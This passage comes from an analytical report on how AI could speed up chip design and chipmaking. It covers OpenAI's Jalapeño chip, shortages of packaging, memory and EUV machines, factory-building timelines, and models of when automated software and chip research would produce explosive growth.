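The nine months run from the first RTL code to tape-out, and the size of the saving depends on the starting point. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) gives just under 20 months from the initial architecture to the first manufactured chip. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, told Tom's Hardware's *This is how AI should be used* that the old norm was 18 months to two years, which would mean development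 time had halved. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* compares the nine months with two to three years "from concept to tape-out", which exaggerates the gain because the concept comes well before the first code.

Nobody designed the same chip without AI, so the models' share of the saving is unknown. The team averaged fewer than 100 people, and Ho gives much of the credit to talented engineers who guided the models. Broadcom did much of the physical design. According to Infobae, OpenAI began the project with o3 and finished with unreleased predecessors of GPT-6 Astra, which could work directly in Verilog, a standard language for describing circuits, and were close to operating some design tools on their own. A project that started today would have these later models' help throughout.

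OpenAI itself reported the figures for two narrower results. AI-guided optimisation reduced the area of certain matrix-multiplication units by 10% compared with a human-optimised design. If those units filled a third of the chip, the whole chip would shrink by about 3%. After the first chips came back from the foundry in May, OpenAI's models also rewrote a program for attention, a central operation in language models, raising its speed from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical limit in about 40 hours. The starting version was barely usable, so the ratio between the two speeds means little, but getting close to the limit in under two days is impressive. The gain came from software, so it needed no further manufacturing.

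Jalapeño appears to be a good chip. Diario TI's *OpenAI presenta los primeros resultados de Jalapeño* reports that it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as systems with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. OpenAI supplied the figures, and analysts at SemiAnalysis watched some of the runs but didn't test the full range of workloads. The comparison also favours OpenAI because Jalapeño will reach data centres closer to the time of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. The chip's performance doesn't show how much AI contributed to it.

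OpenAI planned to install limited quantities of the chip before the end of 2026, and SemiAnalysis expects production to increase during 2027. Going from initial architecture to a first working deployment therefore takes about two years, and the nine months of detailed design are roughly a third of that. HotHardware reports that the next version is due in 2028, with yearly updates afterwards. Even yearly updates would be slow compared with a software loop that can produce a new model every few months.

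### Smaller gains inside the factory

AI and faster computing have sped up calculation at foundries far more than physical production. Light blurs as it prints very fine patterns, so engineers calculate how to distort the mask to get the shape they want. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys have reported making some of these calculations 40 to 60 times faster. Google DeepMind says that Substrate, a company working on semiconductor manufacturing, used AlphaEvolve to speed up its lithography simulations several-fold. Faster calculations let engineers try more ideas on a computer, but they don't move wafers through the factory any faster.

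Wang cites a 2026 industry analysis that associates AI with 3–5% higher equipment throughput in selected applications. This may not deliver chips any sooner unless the faster machine is the one holding up production. AI can also help test finished chips. A study at the chipmaker NXP proposed dropping 42–74% of the tests for some products, but those tests might be quick ones, so dropping them might save little time. The study also did not rule out more faulty chips reaching customers.

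Every trial in research on machines and materials involves the same physical delay. AI might propose a thousand light-sensitive coatings in an hour, but someone must still make the promising ones, apply them to wafers and inspect the result. Better simulations can reduce the number of trials, but their accuracy depends on factory measurements that belong to the chip companies.

### Knowledge held by other companies

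Davidson and colleagues think that specialist know-how will delay the automation of chip research. Process engineers at firms such as TSMC and ASML hold much of this know-how, and much of what they know about which adjustment fixes which defect is unpublished. Chip research is also more varied than software research, so there are more kinds of task to automate.

The AlphaChip dispute shows how little data is available even for layout, which is entirely digital. Cheng and colleagues could find only one public test circuit from Google. They published their results for a commercial 12-nanometre process only as ratios, to protect the foundry's secrets. Goldie and colleagues could not publish their comparison with commercial tools because the software licences forbid it. An AI company that wanted thousands of modern layouts, with records of how each finished chip performed, would have to get them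 from the firms that made the chips.

OpenAI can largely acquire knowledge of architecture and RTL without the consent of the companies that have it. It hired experienced designers and, Ho says, started with no existing code. RTL is a kind of programming, so language models can apply much of what they learned from software. Once the first chip exists, its design history becomes training data that OpenAI owns.

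Physical design is harder to learn this way. OpenAI relied on Broadcom, and TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell* reports that Google, Amazon and Meta have also used Broadcom or its competitor Marvell for services and intellectual property that are difficult to replicate in-house. Broadcom and Marvell willingly sell their help, but they can set terms on what the buyer may keep or use for training.

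Process technology is the least accessible. An AI company could hire process engineers, although trade-secret law restricts what they may bring with them, or it could steal documents. It could also try to rediscover the methods from published physics, and a sufficiently capable AI might get a long way. But the company would still need an advanced factory to test the results, and the firms that own those factories are the ones whose knowledge it was trying to do without. They might be willing to cooperate, since Ho says that chip companies are already asking how OpenAI designed Jalapeño so quickly. A foundry could also run an AI company's model on its own computers and keep both the data and the improvements, in which case the loop would work but the AI company would not control it.

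### How much better chips could get

Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold if it approached Landauer's limit. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy a computer must release as heat to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. It applies to ordinary computers, which discard information as they calculate. Reversible computers, which would keep enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy.

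The limit applies only to energy use. A chip close to it might still be slow or expensive to make, so a millionfold gain in energy efficiency would not necessarily mean a millionfold gain in computing per dollar.

The hundredfold improvement possible within current technology is between six and seven doublings. If every round of design and manufacture doubled performance, which is optimistic, three rounds a year would achieve it in a little over two years. Past returns to hardware research have been high, near 5 by Forethought's estimate, so a shortage of ideas may not be the first thing to slow the loop. But the remaining factor of ten thousand would require a different technology, and probably new machines and materials to make it, which involve the longest delays.

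## What limits chip production and how fast it could grow

A better design lets each chip do more, but factories determine how many chips there are. Because the scarcest input limits output, the number of AI chips the industry finishes in a month is the smallest of three numbers:

chips finished = min(processors, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packaging slots)

A new design can move the bottleneck even if every factory stays the same. Suppose memory makers deliver 640 stacks of HBM a month. That is enough for 80 chips with eight stacks each, but only 53 with twelve. Newer designs do use more memory per chip. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as its older H200.

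The three inputs are also needed at different times. Epoch AI estimates that a chip uses logic-wafer capacity about 16 weeks before it ships and packaging capacity about 8 weeks before, and the memory has to be available by the packaging stage. If a foundry makes more logic wafers today, chip shipments will therefore increase in about four months, provided that there is packaging capacity for them in two months.

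### From packaging to memory to logic

Epoch AI studied these shortages by estimating how much of the world's supply of each component went into AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025.

For logic, the researchers divided TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometre processes, the generations that AI chips use, by estimated wafer prices. They then scaled the result up, because TSMC makes only about 90% of such wafers, and arrived at 3.2–3.5 million. For HBM they used the memory maker Micron's figures for the size of the market, which came to $31.6 billion after a correction for timing. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so they filled in the months between analysts' year-end estimates and got 580,000–625,000 wafers. (A packaging wafer is a disc of silicon wiring on which TSMC mounts processors and memory.)

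To estimate demand, they converted each company's chip revenue into a number of chips, added the unsold chips and parts in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, and multiplied by the components in each chip. They repeated the calculation many times, drawing uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, and reported the median. The four designers had used over 90% of packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of leading-edge logic.

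Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chips in 2025. The evidence is stronger for packaging, where Epoch AI compared use with capacity, so a share above 90% means that little capacity was idle. For HBM, it compared purchases with total sales, and AI companies could buy 90% of the HBM sold even during a glut. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) adds evidence that HBM was scarce. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

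In the explorer's quarterly estimates, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, but not yet all the HBM. Epoch AI attributes about 38% of the HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024 to other buyers, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it. New American export controls then closed the Chinese market, while the four designers moved to chips with more memory. By the second half of 2025 they were using nearly all the HBM, and TSMC's expansion had eased the packaging shortage. Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones, so the shares for 2025 are more reliable than the exact date when memory became a tighter constraint than packaging.

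In the explorer's data, the four designers' share of packaging after that expansion is 80–85%, compared with over 90% in the annual estimate for 2025. The gap is partly due to timing. With the eight-week delay, the annual figure covers packaging from about November 2024 to November 2025, which includes the months when packaging was scarcest. The gap is probably also due to accounting, because the annual estimate adds a year's growth in inventories to demand, while the explorer assigns parts to the quarters in which companies probably used them and allows for chips written off because of export controls. The choice of figure makes little practical difference. If every other customer gave up its share, the four could increase their packaging by 11% from a 90% share, or by about a fifth from 80–85%.

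Spending also shifted toward memory. Epoch AI calculates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the four designers' component costs between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Their total component bill grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Scarcity raises prices, but newer chips also carry more memory, so we can't tell from these totals how much of the increase came from scarcity.

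### Outbidding phones and computers

Phones, computers and network equipment used most of the leading-edge logic wafers in 2025, so AI companies could get more by taking wafers from those uses. This reallocation alone could multiply their supply by at most one divided by the share of wafers they already had.

| Component | Share used by the four designers in 2025 | Maximum growth without new capacity |
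|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | About 12% | 8.3 times |
| HBM | Over 90% | 1.1 times |
| Packaging | Over 90% (80–85% after TSMC's expansion) | 1.1 times (1.2 times) |

AI companies could thus have had about eight times as many logic chips without any new factories, if memory and packaging had kept up. The switch would take only months, because foundries would just have to start different wafers on their existing machines. Only AI chip production would grow, but people outside these industries would notice because there would be few new phones or laptops.

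Memory and packaging could not have kept up at that speed. Eight times the logic would have needed about 375,000 packaging wafers a month, but TSMC had capacity for 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Memory makers can produce a little more HBM than the table suggests. HBM is made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary memory in phones and computers, so they can divert DRAM wafers to it, although stacking requires separate equipment. AI chips also could not take every logic wafer, because data centres need general-purpose processors and network chips from the same production lines.

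AI chips have since taken up much of this reserve. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that AI-related wafers make up just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and projects 86% for 2027, as reported in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. If AI companies outbid all other buyers, their 3-nanometre supply could grow by a factor of about 1.7 in 2026 and 1.2 in 2027. These shares are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, which also covers 5-nanometre wafers and counts only four companies' AI chips. But the reserve matters most at 3 nanometres, because the newest AI chips use that process.

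Phone makers are giving up wafers partly because higher memory prices have weakened demand for phones. TSMC's revenue figures are consistent with this. Smartphones fell from 26% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) to 22% in the second (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), while high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 61% to 66%.

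By mid-2026, nearly every input to AI chip production was in short supply. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes shortages of 3-nanometre wafers and packaging that were spreading to production equipment and the substrates under finished chips. An analyst told TSMC in April that its customers considered wafers their biggest constraint. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and that he would welcome a rival packaging technology because TSMC could then sell more wafers. Both accounts may be right, since a customer with plenty of reserved packaging can still run out of wafers. Memory is also short, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027.

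### The ceiling set by EUV machines

Once AI companies have taken what they can from other industries, more chips require more factories, and every leading-edge factory needs EUV machines. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, calculated how much chip production the world's stock of these machines could support. He measures chips by the power of the data centre they would fill, using one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips as his example.

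That gigawatt needs about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. A 3-nanometre wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million. Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

passes per machine per year = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000

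machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5 machines per gigawatt. Chipmakers already own 250–300 machines, and he expected ASML to deliver about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. That adds up to about 700 machines, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

ASML has since published larger plans. In July it said that it would ship about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, add about 30% to its capacity in 2027 and look into another 30% for 2028 (ASML, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) converts this to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. With both increases, ASML would reach Patel's 2030 figure in 2028. The table starts from 275 machines and assumes that none retire. Patel's figures for 2028 and 2029 are interpolations.

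| Deliveries | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Machines at the end of 2030 | AI chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | 70 | 80 | 87 | 93 | 100 | 705 | 201 GW |
| ASML's plan, then no growth | 65 | 85 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 755 | 216 GW |
| ASML's plan, then 30% growth a year | 65 | 85 | 110 | 143 | 186 | 864 | 247 GW |

Even if ASML delivered almost twice as many machines in 2030 as Patel expected, the ceiling would rise by less than a quarter, because most of the machines in use that year will have arrived earlier. ASML may increase output further. In October it said its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. According to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), the company is looking for ways to expand beyond the second 30% increase, planned for 2028, and it began building another large campus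 in Eindhoven in September.

The speed of each machine is more uncertain than the number of machines. ASML's current model can process 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure, and a model due in early 2027 can process 260. A good part of the gap is explained by demanding layers, which need more light than such ratings usually assume, and by the many installed machines that are older and slower. But if every machine ran at 230, the same 700 machines would be enough for more than 600 gigawatts a year. Patel says he left out speed improvements for simplicity. ASML also sells software upgrades that make installed machines faster with little downtime, and strong demand for them lifted its service and upgrade revenue €300 million above forecast in the second quarter of 2026.

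Other assumptions make 200 gigawatts too high. The calculation assumes that every machine is used for AI, leaving none for phones or computers. It also treats the machines as interchangeable, although they are split between logic and memory factories. Logic makers accounted for 54% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and memory makers for 46%. If EUV becomes the bottleneck, using more EUV machines to relieve the memory shortage would leave fewer for logic factories.

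Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2026, so 200 gigawatts a year would be roughly ten times that. A tenfold increase in four years would be very fast for a manufacturing industry, but slow compared with effective compute, which has recently grown about tenfold every year. The ceiling applies only to the number of chips, and better designs and software would still get more out of each gigawatt.

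### Why ASML can't simply double its output

Each machine combines a light source from San Diego, a moving stage from Connecticut, and another stage and optics from Europe. The optics are about 18 nearly perfect mirrors, each with many thin layers of metal. Carl Zeiss makes the most important parts and, Patel guesses, employs fewer than a thousand people on them. ASML assembles the machine in Eindhoven, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months.

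Some of the delay comes from suppliers' caution rather than physical limits. Chip companies have lived through many booms that ended badly, and Patel describes how each supplier plans for less growth than its customer asks for. By the time an AI company's forecast reaches a maker of mirrors, much of the expected growth has been removed. Suppliers can revise their plans faster than they can train opticians. ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and expected to ship about 65 in 2026, an increase of nearly half, once its customers had signed long-term agreements with their own customers. Its supply chain is therefore more flexible than Patel's description suggests, though one year's growth may have used up slack that later increases would need.

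Chipmakers could also avoid EUV by going back to 7-nanometre chips, which older lithography machines can print with several exposures per layer. Patel thinks this might happen if computing becomes valuable enough. But the chips would use more power, and their performance would fall by more than their arithmetic speed suggests. A large model runs on many chips, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. Each older chip does less of the computation, so more data has to move between chips.

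### What chipmakers are building in late 2026

TSMC spent $101 billion on expansion over the three years to 2025 and plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that nearly 20 chip and packaging factories are under development. The most useful for AI in the next two years are those that will add 3-nanometre wafers. TSMC expects a new factory in Tainan to start volume production in the first half of 2027. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026), another in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028. A factory in Japan is also due in 2028. TSMC's second Arizona factory should start in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC said in April that this factory would make 3-nanometre chips, although Focus Taiwan describes it as a 2-nanometre plant. TSMC also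 plans to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027.

While it waits for these buildings, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production and moving some steps to factories with spare capacity. These measures are quick, but they leave less capacity for the 5-nanometre process, which some AI chips still use.

Packaging can grow faster than logic because the process is simpler. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of over 106,000 wafers a month for TSMC in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported a similar figure in July, based on market talk. At the end of 2023, TSMC could package about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month. If it reaches the target by the end of 2027, it will have doubled its packaging capacity every year for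 four years, almost entirely without the kind of AI or robots assumed in the chip-production loop.

Packaging capacity may still fall short in 2027. UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports an estimate by the research firm DIGITIMES that TSMC's customers will need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers that year, or about 180,000 a month. If capacity climbs evenly from 106,000 to 227,000 wafers a month over the year, it will average about 167,000. DIGITIMES expects some processors to go to other packaging companies, chiefly ASE and Amkor, whose similar work would grow to 5.5 times its 2026 level.

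Equipment for the new lines is also slow to arrive. Chen puts the wait at seven to nine months or more. Tom's Hardware reports that the wait used to be three to six months and is now as long as eight. By July, TSMC's estimate of the equipment it needed had reached 1.9 times the original figure, and the company reportedly stopped bargaining over price so it could get its orders in. Testing capacity may run short next. Blackwell, the chip family that includes the B200, reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the generation before it, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

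### Building a chip factory with AI and robots

The speed of the chip-production loop depends on how quickly AI and robots could build chip factories. According to Wei, people take two to three years to build a factory, then one or two more to bring it to full output. That time goes into five kinds of work, and AI and robots would speed up some of them much more than others.

A chipmaker needs flat, stable land with water, power and permits. AI could compare locations, draw up plans and prepare applications in days, but it can't make an owner sell or shorten the time the law requires for hearings. A company can avoid much of this wait by buying land early, as TSMC did when it acquired a second large plot in Arizona before deciding on every factory it would build there.

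**Clean room.** The production floor needs almost dust-free air and foundations that keep vibration away from the machines. Robots could speed up construction a lot by working through the night, and other factories could make whole sections of the building in advance. Patel mentions a data centre that Amazon built in eight months. A chip factory is much more complicated, but the comparison suggests that construction could take less than two to three years. Concrete would still need time to harden, and builders would still have to finish the roof before installing air ducts.

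To expand chip production, robots would have to make lithography, etching and deposition equipment as well as buildings. They could take over assembly and transport fairly early. Polishing, coating and measuring the mirrors in lithography machines would be harder, because only a few specialists have the skill and a tiny error ruins the part. AI could help suppliers learn those skills and find errors sooner. But more robots would not speed up the coating of each mirror, so suppliers would need more coating equipment to make more mirrors, and someone would have to build that equipment too.

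**Installation.** Technicians reassemble each machine, connect it to gas, water and power, and adjust it until it works properly with the machines used before and after it. In an EUV machine, two stages accelerate in opposite directions at up to nine times the acceleration of gravity and must stay aligned to within about a nanometre. Robots could connect the machines, and AI could propose adjustments within seconds, but someone must still print and measure wafers to check whether an adjustment worked.

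TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona factory by April 2026 and should begin volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. On that schedule, the work inside takes at least 14 months, even for the company with the most experience of doing it. If robots could put up the building overnight, chip production would still be more than a year away at today's pace.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A new factory usually starts with a low yield, and engineers raise it by tracing faults to particular steps. If they wait for finished wafers before starting each new round of corrections, they can complete only about three rounds a year, as with new chip designs. They also get much quicker feedback by inspecting unfinished wafers and testing a few steps at a time. AI could be most valuable here, because the factory produces far more measurements than people can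 study, and a correct diagnosis that eliminated one full round would save about four months. But AI would still have to wait for wafers to reach a step before it could learn from the results.

Copying a factory is also much easier than developing a new process. TSMC says a technology such as A14, which follows its 2-nanometre process, takes five to seven years to develop, prepare capacity for and bring to high volume. In July 2026 its test memory for A14 already had a yield close to 90%, but volume production was still two years away. An AI industry trying to expand quickly would probably copy 3-nanometre factories, whose process is already known, and develop new processes separately.

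### How fast an automated chip industry could double

A four-year construction time doesn't mean that capacity doubles every four years, because companies can build many factories at once. The doubling time depends on two numbers: D, the delay in years between starting a factory and getting chips from it, and k, the new capacity that the industry starts each year as a fraction of what it has. The factories that open today are those it started D years ago, when it was smaller. If capacity grows steadily at a rate g, then

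g = k × e^(−gD)

and the doubling time is 0.69 ÷ g. A k of 0.25 is close to today's rate for EUV machines, since ASML ships about 65 a year to an industry that has 250–300. The table gives doubling times for higher rates and shorter delays.

| New capacity started each year (k) | EUV machines needed in the first year | Delay of 4 years | Delay of 2 years | Delay of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of existing capacity | About 70 | 4.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.4 years |
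| Equal to existing capacity | About 275 | 2.3 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |
| Four times existing capacity | About 1,100 | 1.4 years | 10 months | 7 months |

These illustrations assume that everything a factory needs grows in proportion, but they show where automation would matter most. Cutting the delay from four years to one, while equipment makers keep their present pace, shortens the doubling time only from 4.9 years to 3.4. Quadrupling the supply of equipment while keeping the four-year delay shortens it to 2.3 years. Robots that speed up construction would therefore help less than robots that can make EUV machines, though the EUV-making robots would be much harder to build.

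Doubling chip production about every year seems possible with mature automation. It would require factories to start producing within a year or so of groundbreaking and equipment makers to deliver at least four times as many machines as they do today. TSMC has doubled its packaging lines that fast with human labour, so annual doubling is possible for the simpler steps. Doubling every few months would probably require a different way of making chips, because the delay from groundbreaking to output would have to be well under a year, and an advanced wafer alone spends about a third of a year in the factory.

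The people who build factories are more sceptical. When analysts asked Wei about Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk is planning with Tesla and SpaceX, he said there are "no shortcuts", a phrase he repeated throughout the year. In July he contrasted changing foundries with buying milk from a different shop, since a chip designer needs about five years to learn a new foundry's technology, test it and build up production.

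Wei has more experience of this than almost anyone, though he also has a reason to discourage customers from leaving. His company, TSMC, has more money and more eager customers than ever, yet in April it still expected supply to remain tight through 2027. That supports part of his argument, since money and urgency alone evidently don't produce a factory in a year. But TSMC has also asked builders and equipment makers to bring their schedules forward, which weakens another part, because it shows the schedules could be shortened somewhat. We can infer little from either fact about a non-human workforce, which doesn't yet exist, because all of Wei's experience is with human engineers, who are always in short supply.

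Musk's Terafab project will test Wei's figures before any robot does. Musk is aiming for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, little more than two years after he announced the project, whereas Wei's figures imply three to five years. Musk admits that his dates are very uncertain. TSMC is discussing whether it could use part of the site, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any factory it shares, while Musk intends Terafab to run its factories independently.

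## When software and chip research alone are enough for an explosion

New factories are the slowest source of extra computing power, so an explosion that didn't need them would come sooner. Better software needs no new factories, but estimates of its returns fall on both sides of 1, the level above which a fully automated loop speeds up. Better chips can often come from existing factories, though each round of design and manufacture takes months. The software and chip loops could also work together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much AI would have to automate for growth to keep accelerating. It treats the economy as a network in which progress in one field speeds up research in the others.

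### Two technologies that help each other

The simplest case has two technologies, software and hardware, that both get harder to improve as they advance. But AI researchers run on both, so if software becomes twice as efficient, or chips become twice as fast, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and assign them to either field.

Suppose AI does all the research in both fields, and each field has returns of 0.6. The AI workforce has been growing by 10% a year, so software improves by about 6% a year. If chips stay the same, the workforce can grow only as fast as software improves, so its growth falls to 6%, then to 3.6%, and continues toward zero. If chips also improve by 6%, the workforce grows by about 12%. Both fields then improve by about 7%, so growth speeds up even though neither field could have sustained it alone.

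An explosion occurs if the returns in the two fields sum to more than 1. Here the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. With returns of 0.4 in each field, it would be 0.8, and the two loops would die out together.

### The full condition

The full model adds research in all other fields, which I'll call general research for short, and the production of ordinary goods and services. Production matters because the economy spends part of its output on chips. The AI workforce, C, is then a product of three things:

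C = S × H × K

S is the quality of the software, H is the computing power that a dollar buys, and K is the amount invested in chips. If C grows by 10% and AI does a fifth of the tasks in some field, the model treats this as a 2% increase in that field's total labour. Explosive growth requires

f(production) + 1 × f(software research) + 5 × f(chip research) + 0.53 × f(general research) > 1

where each f is the share of workers' tasks that AI does in that field. The left-hand side is the growth in the AI workforce that eventually follows from each 1% of earlier growth, through better software, better chips and more money to buy them. Above 1, every round of growth produces a larger one.

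Software research has a weight of 1, equal to its returns, r. That value lies between Ho and Whitfill's estimates from OpenAI's inputs and their estimates from published papers.

The weight of 5 for chip research comes from the history of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled a little over four times while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort.

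Returns to research have been much lower in the economy as a whole, at about 0.32, meaning that productivity has doubled only about once for every three doublings of research effort. Higher productivity also raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in buildings and machines, which raise output again. The model includes this effect by dividing 0.32 by labour's share of income, about 0.6, which gives 0.53.

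Production has a weight of 1 for a similar reason. If AI does 10% of workers' tasks, it directly accounts for only 6% of output, because workers earn about 60% of income. Investment in buildings and machines raises the long-run effect to 10%.

| What AI automates | Sum of the weights | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 1 | About 100% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
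| Software and chip research equally | 6 | 17% |
| General research only | 0.53 | Impossible |
| All four equally | 7.53 | 13% |

The threshold for chip research is much lower because each improvement has taken little additional effort. A task in chip research counts five times as much as a task in production, and nearly ten times as much as one in general research. Growth also rises steeply before automation reaches the threshold. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the same work by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, says that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

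### A singularity within six years

The paper also simulates a case in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in chip research, production and general research. In this simulation, output becomes infinite within six years. The sum is 1.33, with 1 from software, 0.25 from chip research, 0.05 from production and 0.03 from general research.

As with the toy model from 1985, infinite output is a property of the equations. The more useful result is that an explosion in this model requires little automation outside AI companies. Fully automating software research brings the sum exactly to the threshold, so even a small contribution from elsewhere pushes it over.

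Chip research supplies most of that contribution. If AI did no production and no general research, the sum would still be 1.25, so the explosion would not need the rest of the economy to change. It would take longer, because spending on chips would no longer grow with the AI workforce.

The six-year figure is also less robust than the condition for an explosion. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues caution that an economy only just above the threshold might need many decades to reach runaway growth, and that physical constraints on building computing capacity could also cause delays. Slow chipmaking and factory construction can hold up growth for a long time without changing the sum.

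### Ordinary output during a confined explosion

The same equations show what would happen to everyone else. Ordinary output, Y, depends on general technology (A), on buildings and machines (B), and on labour. Part of that labour can come from people (L) and part from AI (C):

Y = A × B^0.4 × (C^f × L^(1−f))^0.6

Here f is the share of workers' tasks that AI does in production. If f is zero, C^f equals 1 however large C is, so the AI workforce drops out of the equation. If AI also does no general research, A keeps growing at its old rate. Software and chips could then improve a millionfold while national output kept growing by about 2% a year. This explosion is confined in two of the three senses, because both the automated work and the growth stay inside the AI and chip industries. The equations don't model who controls it.

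An explosion doesn't require more chip factories either. Spending on chips can stay at its usual share of output, and as old chips wear out, the same money buys better ones. Whether investors would keep funding an AI industry that sells nothing to the rest of the economy is a separate question.

In this version of the model, though, the explosion stays confined only if f is almost exactly zero. Suppose AI does 5% of workers' tasks in production. A thousandfold increase in the AI workforce then raises output by 23% at first, and by 41% once investment has caught up. A millionfold increase eventually doubles output. As C goes to infinity, so does output, for any f above zero.

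The share of tasks that AI automates would probably not stay at 5%. The model assumes that AI does the same tasks even if it becomes a million times more plentiful or much more capable, but better AI would be able to do more of them. Growth would stay inside the AI and chip industries only if something kept AI out of other industries: a lack of robots, legal restrictions, slow adoption, or a company that preferred to use its best models itself.

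### How far to trust the figure for chips

The weight of 5 describes several decades in which engineers kept shrinking transistors. It may not describe the next few years.

Forethought starts from the same historical figure and adjusts it. Chip research uses equipment and materials as well as labour, and automation supplies only the labour. If labour accounts for 60% of the inputs, returns fall from 5 to 3. Forethought then doubles the figure to 6, because better chips let a company both run more AI researchers and train smarter ones. It reduces this to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and lowers it again, without giving a number, because many experts think current chip technology is approaching its physical limits. It still expects a result comfortably above 1.

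The doubling is the least certain of these steps because it depends on how much more a smarter researcher discovers, which nobody has measured well. The table shows how the condition changes if the returns are lower.

| Returns to chip research | Chip research alone | Software and chip research equally | Sum in the six-year simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 17% | 1.33 |
| 3 | 33% | 25% | 1.23 |
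| 1 | 100% | 50% | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | Impossible | 67% | 1.10 |

The thresholds rise quickly, but the sum in the simulation barely changes, because software research contributes 1 to it. The result therefore depends much more on the estimate for software. If returns to software research were 0.8, the sum would be 1.13. If they were below about 0.67, the sum would fall below 1 and there would be no explosion.

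Physical limits are a more basic problem for the estimate of 5. If each doubling of cumulative effort kept producing five doublings of performance, chip researchers would use up the hundredfold improvement left in current technology by the time cumulative effort had grown 2.5-fold. A large AI workforce could put in that much effort soon after it started work. Either the returns would fall long before then, or researchers would have to switch to a different technology whose returns nobody knows. The historical figure is evidence that chip research might start an acceleration, but not that it would sustain one.

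Chip research could help in another way, by making experiments cheaper. That would relieve the shortage of computing that, in Ho and Whitfill's intermediate case, cuts returns to software research from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63. Suppose that AI does all software research, none of the work in the rest of the economy, and a share f of chip research. At the lower estimate, the condition becomes

0.4 + (1 + 0.8) × 5 × f > 1

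The 1 in brackets stands for the additional AI researchers that better chips can run, and the 0.8 stands for the additional experiments. AI would have to do about 7% of chip research to start an explosion, or 3% at the higher estimate. If returns to chip research are 3 instead of 5, the range rises to 5–11%.

So a software loop that dies out on a fixed stock of chips might keep going with modest help from chip research. The calculation favors this conclusion by assuming that more thinking can always make up for some of the missing experiments, and by ignoring the physical experiments that chip research needs.

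### Weak links

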